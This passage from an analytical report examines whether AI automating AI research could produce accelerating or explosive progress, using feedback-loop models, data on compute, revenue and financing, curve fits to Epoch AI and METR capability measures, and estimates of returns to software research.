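Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They average published estimates from three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and therefore a feedback gain of about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress ends up more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, and it assumes the gain stays constant while A grows 500-fold.

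### The time it takes to go round the loop

In that calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Chan and colleagues report that a single training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but the equations include no delay between any improvement and its effect on the next piece of research.

Ord calls the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability then cannot reach infinity by any date, however strong the feedback. This rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, but growth can still be much faster than exponential. For example, if each generation adds the square of the current level, a level of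 2 grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) examines how a delay affects a feedback loop near the threshold. It uses a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the strength of AI's feedback on research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it exceeds 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In this section's model, with capability measured as the logarithm of A, the number is αλ/β, the same as the feedback gain αr. Burtsev also multiplies the feedback by the fraction of AI's contributions that get through testing and into the next system, so a developer that can use only half of what its AI researchers produce has half the gain.

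In Burtsev's model, a delay limits the speed of any acceleration above the threshold but does not move the threshold itself. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double, no matter how much research the developer pays for. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold may therefore be hard to distinguish from an ordinary speed-up.

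Research difficulty may also increase faster than Jones's constant β allows. Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm has a frontier and that progress becomes ever harder as AI approaches it, so even strong feedback must eventually fall below the threshold. In one set of simulations, AI without feedback gets halfway to the frontier after 24 years and 80% of the way after 96. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that stays below 1, shortens these times to 21 and 74 years. Stronger feedback, with a reproduction number that exceeds 1 only for a period before the halfway point, shortens them to 13 and 25 years. Burtsev chose most of the inputs for illustration, so these times are not forecasts. A new paradigm could move the frontier outwards and begin another period of acceleration.

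A loop can also run through several companies. Suppose two laboratories each have a gain of 0.7 from their own AI and 0.5 from the other's improvements, which reach them through publications, departing staff or shared tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but by Burtsev's method their combined reproduction number is 1.2. An evaluator who studied only one laboratory would measure a gain of 0.7 and count the other's contribution as an outside input.

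## Which parts of hardware growth come from outside

The equations for the software loop take K, the compute that runs AI researchers, as given. That was a safe assumption while AI earned almost nothing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, and that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year. The companies spend much of this money on chips, so AI progress now causes some of the growth in hardware, though how much varies considerably between parts of that growth.

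### The parts of compute growth

The compute that goes into a model is the product of four quantities:

training compute = world's AI compute × developer's share of it × fraction of that share used for the run × length of the run

The world's AI compute depends in turn on how much companies spend on chips and how much performance each dollar buys.

| Part | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| World's stock of AI compute | about 3× in 2025 |
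| – chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year since 2023 |
| – capital spending of the largest cloud companies | about 1.7× a year |
| Developer's share of the world's stock | about 1.3× in 2025, for OpenAI |
| Fraction used for the final training run | no reliable trend |
| Length of the run | 1.4× a year since 2020 |

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The growth rates of world stock, share and run length multiply to about 5.6× a year, close to the 5× a year by which training compute for the largest language models has grown since 2020. The match is loose because the figures cover different years and developers disclose little.

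Newly sold compute grows 2.5× a year. If each dollar buys 1.49× as much performance each year, higher spending must account for the remaining factor of 1.7. Better chips then account for a little under half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The cost of a single training run rises faster, by 3.5× a year, because developers also pay for longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips. Better chips therefore account for only about a quarter of the growth in compute per training run.

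### Chips were improving before AI could help

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar has grown at almost the same rate over a longer period. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is growth of about 49% a year over nine years. The comparison is crude because it covers only two chips, but it shows no sign that AI has sped up chip progress.

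Hardware performance per dollar grows in bursts. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Someone who looked only at the later period could easily credit AI by mistake, because the speedup came just as AI became useful to engineers.

AI now contributes to chip design. Google has used a machine-learning system, AlphaChip, to arrange components on several generations of TPUs, its own AI chips. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU. But these are small parts of a long process, and design is only part of what buyers pay for. High-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Better circuit layouts also do little to relieve the 2025 bottlenecks on chip production,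 which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies as this memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit.

### Where the money comes from

Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4–5× a year between 2010 and May 2024. For most of that time, AI could not do research and earned little, so investors and older, profitable businesses paid for the chips. Compute still grows at about the same rate, but AI customers now pay for much more of it. A steady growth rate can therefore hide a change in its cause. For example, AI revenue may have prevented a slowdown that would have come when the earlier sources of money ran short.

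The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5× in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic alone took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

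Companies also base spending on revenue they expect but have yet to earn. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, most of it for TPUs and the rest for five data centres. Lenders agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Chip orders may therefore come before the AI improvements and revenue growth that an analyst might expect to precede them. AI progress still feeds back into hardware growth in such a case, but it does so through lenders' beliefs about future models, which may be wrong.

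Two things weaken the link from better AI to more chips. First, revenue can grow without recent progress, as more people take up existing models. You and Bye expect revenue to keep rising for a while even if the models stopped improving. Second, extra spending on compute may only raise its price. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the price of renting compute historically fell about 30% a year but rose about 30% in four months in early 2026. When supply is that tight, a developer can spend more and get little extra compute.

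### Longer runs and shifting priorities

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, by Epoch AI's estimate. This source is running out, because a developer that starts a run later can use better chips and better algorithms. Beyond a certain length, it would have done better to wait. If both improve exponentially, the longest worthwhile run is:

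longest run = 1 / (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency + growth rate of chip performance per dollar)

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.35× (an older estimate), the limit on training run length is 1/(1.10 + 0.30) years, or about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. By speeding up software progress, AI would reduce a hardware input, the length of training runs. If software progress doubled in speed, so that efficiency grew 9× a year, the limit would drop to 4.8 months, and developers would need almost twice as many chips to put the same compute into a run.

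A company's managers decide how to divide its compute, and they can change the division in weeks. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. OpenAI could therefore have doubled the compute for those runs without buying more chips, by cutting experiments and other research by a ninth. In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though the company's total compute roughly quadrupled that year.

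Better AI also affects this division, because paying users and AI agents that do research both need chips. The chip count alone may understate how much work AI can do. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6×.

### A model with two loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes hardware growth an outcome of the model. It treats research as a network of sectors, each with its own diminishing returns. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, which creates a technological loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns.

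A simplified version with two sectors, software and chips, shows how the loops combine. Better chips add to AI work just as better software does, so a 1% improvement in either makes 1% more AI work available to both kinds of research. Give each sector its own automation share α and returns r, and let ε be the percentage by which spending on chips rises when AI work rises by 1%. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, growth accelerates when:

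(α × r for software) + (α × r for chips) + ε > 1

The first two terms are the technological loop and ε is the economic one. Suppose AI does all software research and r for software is 0.8, so the software loop alone falls short of 1. The Moore's law data of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for transistor density. If performance per dollar responds to research in the same way, an automation share of only 5% in chip research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05. An ε of 0.25 would have the same effect without any AI in chip research.

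The example is sensitive to the returns in hardware, which may be lower today than in the decades Bloom and colleagues studied. If r for chips is 2, the same 5% adds only 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Growth then depends on outside inputs in the long run, although the loops together amplify those inputs twice as much as the software loop would alone.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and the other sectors 5% automated, growth in their model becomes infinite, a singularity, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Fully automating software research and automating further tasks that quickly are both demanding conditions. The six years begin only once AI does all software research, and real factories cannot grow infinitely fast, so the date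 is best read as a sign of how strong the combined feedback loops could be.

An earlier Forethought essay, based on mathematical work by two of the same economists, puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops would probably arrive in that order, with the one least likely to sustain acceleration first, because a developer can install better software in days, but a new chip design has to be manufactured, and higher production may require new factories.

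### How soon revenue can become computing power

A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, and costs about $38 billion up front. If a company waits for revenue from a model released in early 2027 before ordering a data centre, the centre will open in 2029. About three such rounds fit into the simulation's six years.

A single developer can increase its compute much faster by taking over existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The deal also includes part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year. It gave Anthropic more compute without adding any to the world's supply.

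This kind of growth has a ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

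Sources disagree on whether capital already limits hardware growth. An article in The Information, based on a panel of executives from three specialist cloud companies, calls it the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. Both may be right about different borrowers. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of Anthropic's debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of that debt, but 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion that lacked this protection and ranked lower for repayment. A company without a rich supplier behind it would probably find it much harder to raise capital. The largest cloud companies also have less spare cash than before. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of five of them would exceed their operating cash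 flow in the third quarter.

Electric power and building sites are harder to expand quickly. Anthropic's partners spread its data centres over five sites, partly because the local developers already had grid connections and permits.

For the economic loop to add much to AI progress before about 2030, lenders would have to keep financing capacity well before the revenue arrives, and revenue would have to keep growing fast enough to justify their confidence. Suppliers of power, memory and packaging would also have to expand quickly, or the extra money would mostly raise prices. In the next year or two, the loop can do more to move chips between companies than to increase the total number of chips.

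### When to treat hardware as an outside input

A part of hardware growth counts as outside if it would have been the same over the period without the AI improvement whose effect is being measured. The table applies this rule to improvements made at the start of each period.

| Period | World's compute | One developer's compute | Chip performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year | Outside | Partly feedback, through revenue and rented chips | Outside |
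| Two to four years | Partly feedback, through new data centres | Largely feedback | Mostly outside |
| Longer | Largely feedback, if AI revenue keeps growing | Largely feedback | Partly feedback, if AI takes over chip research |

Whether hardware counts as an outside input depends as much on the comparison as on the period. To estimate how much AI's help with research sped up a developer's progress in 2026, an evaluator would compare the developer with the same company in the same year, had its researchers worked without AI. The company would still have had most of its chips, because it had ordered them based on earlier models and expected sales. Those chips are an outside input in this comparison, even if AI revenue paid for all of them, and the experiments they made possible are a rival explanation for any speed-up.

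Now suppose the evaluator asks how capable AI would be in 2030 if models had stopped improving in 2025. Revenue would eventually have levelled off, and investors would have cancelled many of the planned data centres. The chips in those data centres are part of the AI-driven growth, so an estimate that assumed they would be built anyway would understate how much AI progress had contributed to itself.

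## What the shape of a progress curve can show

Developers seldom publish how many researchers they employ or how they divide their chips, but anyone can plot the test scores of the models they release, so many forecasters have looked for signs of AI feedback in the resulting curve. A curve can show that progress has sped up, and sometimes that it is still speeding up. It is much harder to identify the cause from the curve, because very different causes can produce the same curve for years.

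### Three worlds with the same recent curve

Take the growth model with λ at 1 and β at 0.8, so that r is 1.25. People do all the research, their number grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows at 0.5 a year. Then the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles to 1.0. This could happen in at least three ways:

- Hiring world: AI still contributes nothing, but the research staff now grows at 0.8 a year.
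- Amplifier world: staff and AI compute both grow at 0.4 a year, and AI does enough of the research to raise the feedback gain from 0 to 0.5.
- Runaway world: staff and AI compute grow at 0.4 a year here too, but the gain has just risen to 1.1.

Algorithmic efficiency has a long-run growth rate of 1.0 in the hiring and amplifier worlds, but in the runaway world its growth rate only passes through 1.0. The earlier rise from 0.5 to 1.0 could look the same in all three worlds, because a well-timed round of hiring can offset any difference in how quickly they adjust. The table gives the growth rate after it reaches 1.0, both if outside inputs keep growing and if the developer freezes its staff and chips.

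| | Today | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring world, inputs growing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amplifier world, inputs growing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Runaway world, inputs growing | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.95 | 6.19 |
| Hiring world, inputs frozen | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Amplifier world, inputs frozen | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
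| Runaway world, inputs frozen | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.32 |

As long as inputs keep growing, the hiring and amplifier worlds produce the same progress curve, so more years of test scores would not distinguish them. The runaway world's curve diverges, but after six months its growth rate is only 28% higher, a difference that noise in real measurements could easily hide.

If the developer freezes its inputs, growth halves in 15 months in the hiring world and in 30 months in the amplifier world. This result is ambiguous because the speed of the fall depends on β × (1 − gain). A hiring world with a β of 0.4 would slow down at the same rate as the amplifier world, so an analyst also needs a separate estimate of β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth that keeps rising under frozen inputs is better evidence of a gain above 1, although a burst of new automation can also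 make growth rise for a while.

Outside inputs alone can in fact explain any curve at all. Rearranging the law of motion gives the research effort that would produce a given history of A without help from AI:

E = (growth rate of A × A^β)^(1/λ)

Hiring fails as an explanation for the curve only when the required growth in research effort becomes implausible. To match the runaway scenario's curve by hiring, a developer would have to expand its research effort 3.6× a year at first and 20× a year two years later. Anyone with access to its payroll could check whether it had, so the payroll and the curve together would be decisive evidence.

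### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether real progress has departed from a straight line. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one kink, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The other five curves bend smoothly upwards. The mildest rises only slightly faster than a straight line, and the steepest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

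A flexible curve can follow almost any data the analyst has already seen, so Epoch AI scored the curves on prediction. It fitted each curve to only the early models, measured the forecast errors on later models, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the next six months, a period Epoch had chosen in advance. The broad conclusions stayed the same across several ways of selecting the models, such as using only those that set a new record or only the main numbered releases of three companies.

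The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so the study establishes a speed-up since 2023 but not a precise growth rate. The test also slightly favored the two separate lines, because Epoch AI included one for reasoning models knowing that they had arrived. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known they were coming.

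Only WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. That suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for each success, so progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

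A curve that breaks once to a faster, steady pace can easily be mistaken for a hyperbola. Suppose an index starts at 100, gains 10 points a year for three years and then gains 20 points a year for two. The curve 30 + 700/(10 − t), with t in years, matches the index exactly at years 0, 3 and 5 and is never more than about 3.4 points off in between. But this hyperbola reaches infinity in year 10. By year 7 it is at 263, while the index, still gaining 20 points a year, is at 210. A good hyperbolic fit to past scores is therefore weak evidence for self-sustaining acceleration if the data contain one known change of method.

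Reasoning models were such a change. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and spent more compute on each answer, among other things, and Epoch AI does not try to separate the effects. AI feedback probably didn't cause this break. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had only a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about six minutes, so it could have done little of the research. Researchers found a better way to train models, which can explain the break without faster growth in chips or staff. The gains may continue for as long as researchers keep improving and scaling up that kind of training, so they are also a rival explanation for the later trend break at Anthropic.

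### The bend in METR's time horizons

When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the time horizon with other METR researchers, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts:

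| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A fall in doubling time from 196 days to 89 makes progress 2.2 times as fast, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models. But some of the change comes from the new set of tasks, which shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because two versions of GPT-4 did worse on it and GPT-5 did better. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Estimates for short periods are also unreliable because they are based on few models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025,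 a much smaller speed-up.

Measuring progress by task length may have exaggerated the bend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at about an hour. Steady improvement would have looked like a sudden burst in those years.

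This cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 320 minutes, so the horizon kept doubling in less than four months after leaving the easy stretch. The ECI, which doesn't use human completion times, also bent upwards. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

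The horizon's growth may have sped up once without continuing to accelerate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that an exponential fits much better than a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* covers models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and finds that four curves fit them about equally well: an exponential, two that rise faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. The exponential is forecast to reach a horizon of one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. A quadratic curve for the logarithm of the horizon reaches the same points in November 2027 and December 2029, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches a month. The analysis also includes a curve that becomes infinite on some date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the initial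 assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

In 2026 the models became too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, either a further speed-up or a slowdown could have gone unnoticed. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Choosing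 what to study also takes judgment, so an accelerating time horizon on coding tasks could overstate how much AI adds to research.

### Why a time horizon can outrun an exponential without feedback

A time horizon should eventually rise faster than exponentially even if AI contributes nothing to research. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task that people can. Such a system could do human tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply the horizon would depart from exponential growth.

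A simple calculation shows how steady improvement could produce the bend. Suppose a model has a constant chance per hour of making a mistake that it can't repair. Its 50% time horizon is then ln 2, or 0.69, divided by that hourly failure rate. If each year of research removes two percentage points from the failure rate, the horizon changes as follows:

| Failure rate per hour | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
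|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (hours) | 6.9 | 8.7 | 11.6 | 17.3 | 34.7 | infinite |

The failure rate falls by the same amount every year, yet the horizon becomes infinite in five years. If research instead halved the failure rate at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially forever. Neither case involves feedback, and the shape of the curve depends on how skill translates into task length.

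A sudden bend in the time horizon would therefore be weak evidence for a feedback loop unless other measures bent too. The ECI is less prone to this problem because its scores need not become infinite when a system can finish every human task. But equal gains on the ECI do not necessarily represent equal gains in capability, so a bend in both measures would be more convincing than a bend in only one.

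### Hyperbolas in economic history

Economists and demographers tried to detect self-sustaining growth from long curves well before modern AI. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, studied world population since one million BC. More people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people. The loop is the same as the one in AI research, with people in the place of AI researchers. Its simplest equation is:

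growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B is the strength of the feedback. If B = 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with y, and y becomes infinite on a finite date. Kremer predicted that the growth rate would be proportional to population for most of history (B = 1), and the data supported this.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that date, the world had a little over eight billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year. The loop had weakened soon after 1960, as families in richer countries had fewer children and better technology no longer brought proportionally more people. The curve had fitted the data well, but the data contained no sign that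 one link in the loop was about to change.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, repeated the exercise for world output since 10,000 BC with better statistics. Kremer's method treated each period's random error as independent, but in a growing system a plague or a lucky invention changes the starting point for all later growth. Roodman built this into the equation and estimated B at 0.55, which means each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69 if the equation continues to hold, which is in doubt.

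Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman reads the projection as a sign that growth may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In the paper's theory, the long, steady growth of US income per person is puzzling because steady growth almost never occurs when every input responds to output. Economists usually get steady growth in their models by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. By the same reasoning, a long straight line on the ECI suggests that outside inputs still set the pace of AI progress. AI could also be contributing, since a straight line appears in the amplifier world too.

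*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the Neolithic Revolution until the 20th century. That is narrower than saying growth was faster than exponential. Roodman's B of 0.55 contradicts exact proportionality but still implies infinite output in finite time. A more basic problem is that nobody counted people or goods for most of the period, so the oldest figures are rough estimates. The general rise in growth rates also has another explanation. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with a sum of exponentials, in which farming and then industry each brought a faster rate of steady growth. The disagreement over reasoning models is also between a smooth hyperbola and a few straight lines with breaks, and history offers only two or three breaks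 from which to judge.

Kremer's other test compared societies that had no contact with each other before long-distance travel and so could not share technology. If population drives invention, those with larger starting populations should have advanced faster, and Kremer found that they had. This comparison is much better evidence about the cause than a single world series, because a change that affected all the societies equally could not explain the difference between them.

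### Tests that look at inputs and shares

The economist William Nordhaus combined growth rates with other evidence in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He treated computers and software as "information capital", which a growing economy can produce in ever larger amounts. If this capital can easily replace labour, it takes over a rising share of production, and growth depends more and more on the input that improves fastest. If it can't, labour becomes the bottleneck, as in Baumol's account of slowly improving industries.

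In one simulation, the workforce is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and capital can replace labour fairly easily. Growth accelerates for about 70 years and then, in Nordhaus's words, "goes off the charts". The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because the economy accumulates capital that can replace workers, even though machines never speed up research.

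Nordhaus therefore warns that rising productivity growth does not provide "a strong differential diagnosis", because it could have other sources, and adds five further tests:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the United States |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | No; it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
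| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Yes, but it would take over a century to dominate |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No |

The 80% mark matters because economic growth passes 20% a year at about that point in the simulation. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. His data end around 2015, before language models had any economic importance. The two dates come from extending past trends at their recent pace, which is questionable when growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, and Nordhaus admits that his projection for capital's share is primitive. The tests also concern the whole economy rather than AI research.

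Growth is 1.0 today in all three worlds described at the start of this section, but the automation share α is 0 in the hiring world, 0.4 in the amplifier world and 0.88 in the runaway world. If a developer paid people and AI in proportion to what each added to research, α would also be the share of its research budget spent on AI work. We could then tell the worlds apart immediately from the budget, while doing so from test scores could take years or never be possible. Real budgets are harder to interpret, because a developer may run its AI researchers on chips that it bought for customers, and what it spends on them may differ greatly from what they contribute.

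## Estimates of the returns to software research

The feedback gain αr depends equally on r and the automation share. Researchers can estimate r from years when people did almost all the research, because r describes how much software improves in response to research effort, whether people or AI supply it. Central estimates for software run from just below 1 to about 4. Most of the error ranges include 1, the value above which the loop sustains itself once AI does all the research.

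### One estimate from start to finish

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, but this ratio is exact only in the steady state. Rearranging the law of motion gives a version that also works outside it:

r = (g_A + s/β) / g_E

Here s is the growth rate of g_A, which is zero in the steady state. If progress is slowing, s is negative and the simple ratio is too high, because easy early improvements produced some of the measured progress.

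The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues estimated its efficiency from the Elo ratings of successive versions, the usual measure of chess strength. An engine also gains Elo points when it has more computing time, about 99 for each doubling, so they could convert each version's gain into an equivalent increase in computing. By this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year. For research effort, they used the number of tests that developers run each day to check proposed changes, which grew 23% a year. The simple ratio of the two growth rates is 0.55/0.23, or 2.4.

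They then estimated λ and β by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the whole record of 255 measurements most probable. Their statistical model allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to judge positions with a small neural network. The best fit is λ = 0.392, β = 0.476 and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

The fitted values also show why the simple ratio was so far off. With an r of 0.825, effort that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19%. At a pace of 55%, the growth rate itself would be falling by about 17% a year. Putting this into the formula gives:

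r = (0.55 − 0.172/0.476) / 0.23 ≈ 0.82

The simple ratio was almost three times too high.

A fit like this needs effort and efficiency to move somewhat independently, but in US data from 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. The 67 years of data therefore contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three unrelated years would. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for the US economy at about 0.25 but could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

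Two models of Stockfish's progress, one that included research effort (testing) and one that didn't, were fitted to the first 80% of the record. The model with effort made the remaining 20% about 16 times as probable. This is reasonable evidence that testing drove progress, though the cut-off was deliberately placed after the 2020 jump.

### Fields with only one growth rate

Few fields keep records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single average growth rate of efficiency and a count of the people who had published on the subject. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Before they added any data, their 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.

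| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Simple ratio | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | about 1.5 years | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
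| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, have the highest estimated r, at 3.54, although their efficiency grew fairly slowly. The simple ratio implies that the number of authors grew only about 8% a year, so each added author appears to have contributed a lot. But the estimate deserves little weight, because Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for efficiency by combining Moore's law with one sentence in a study's abstract, which says that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

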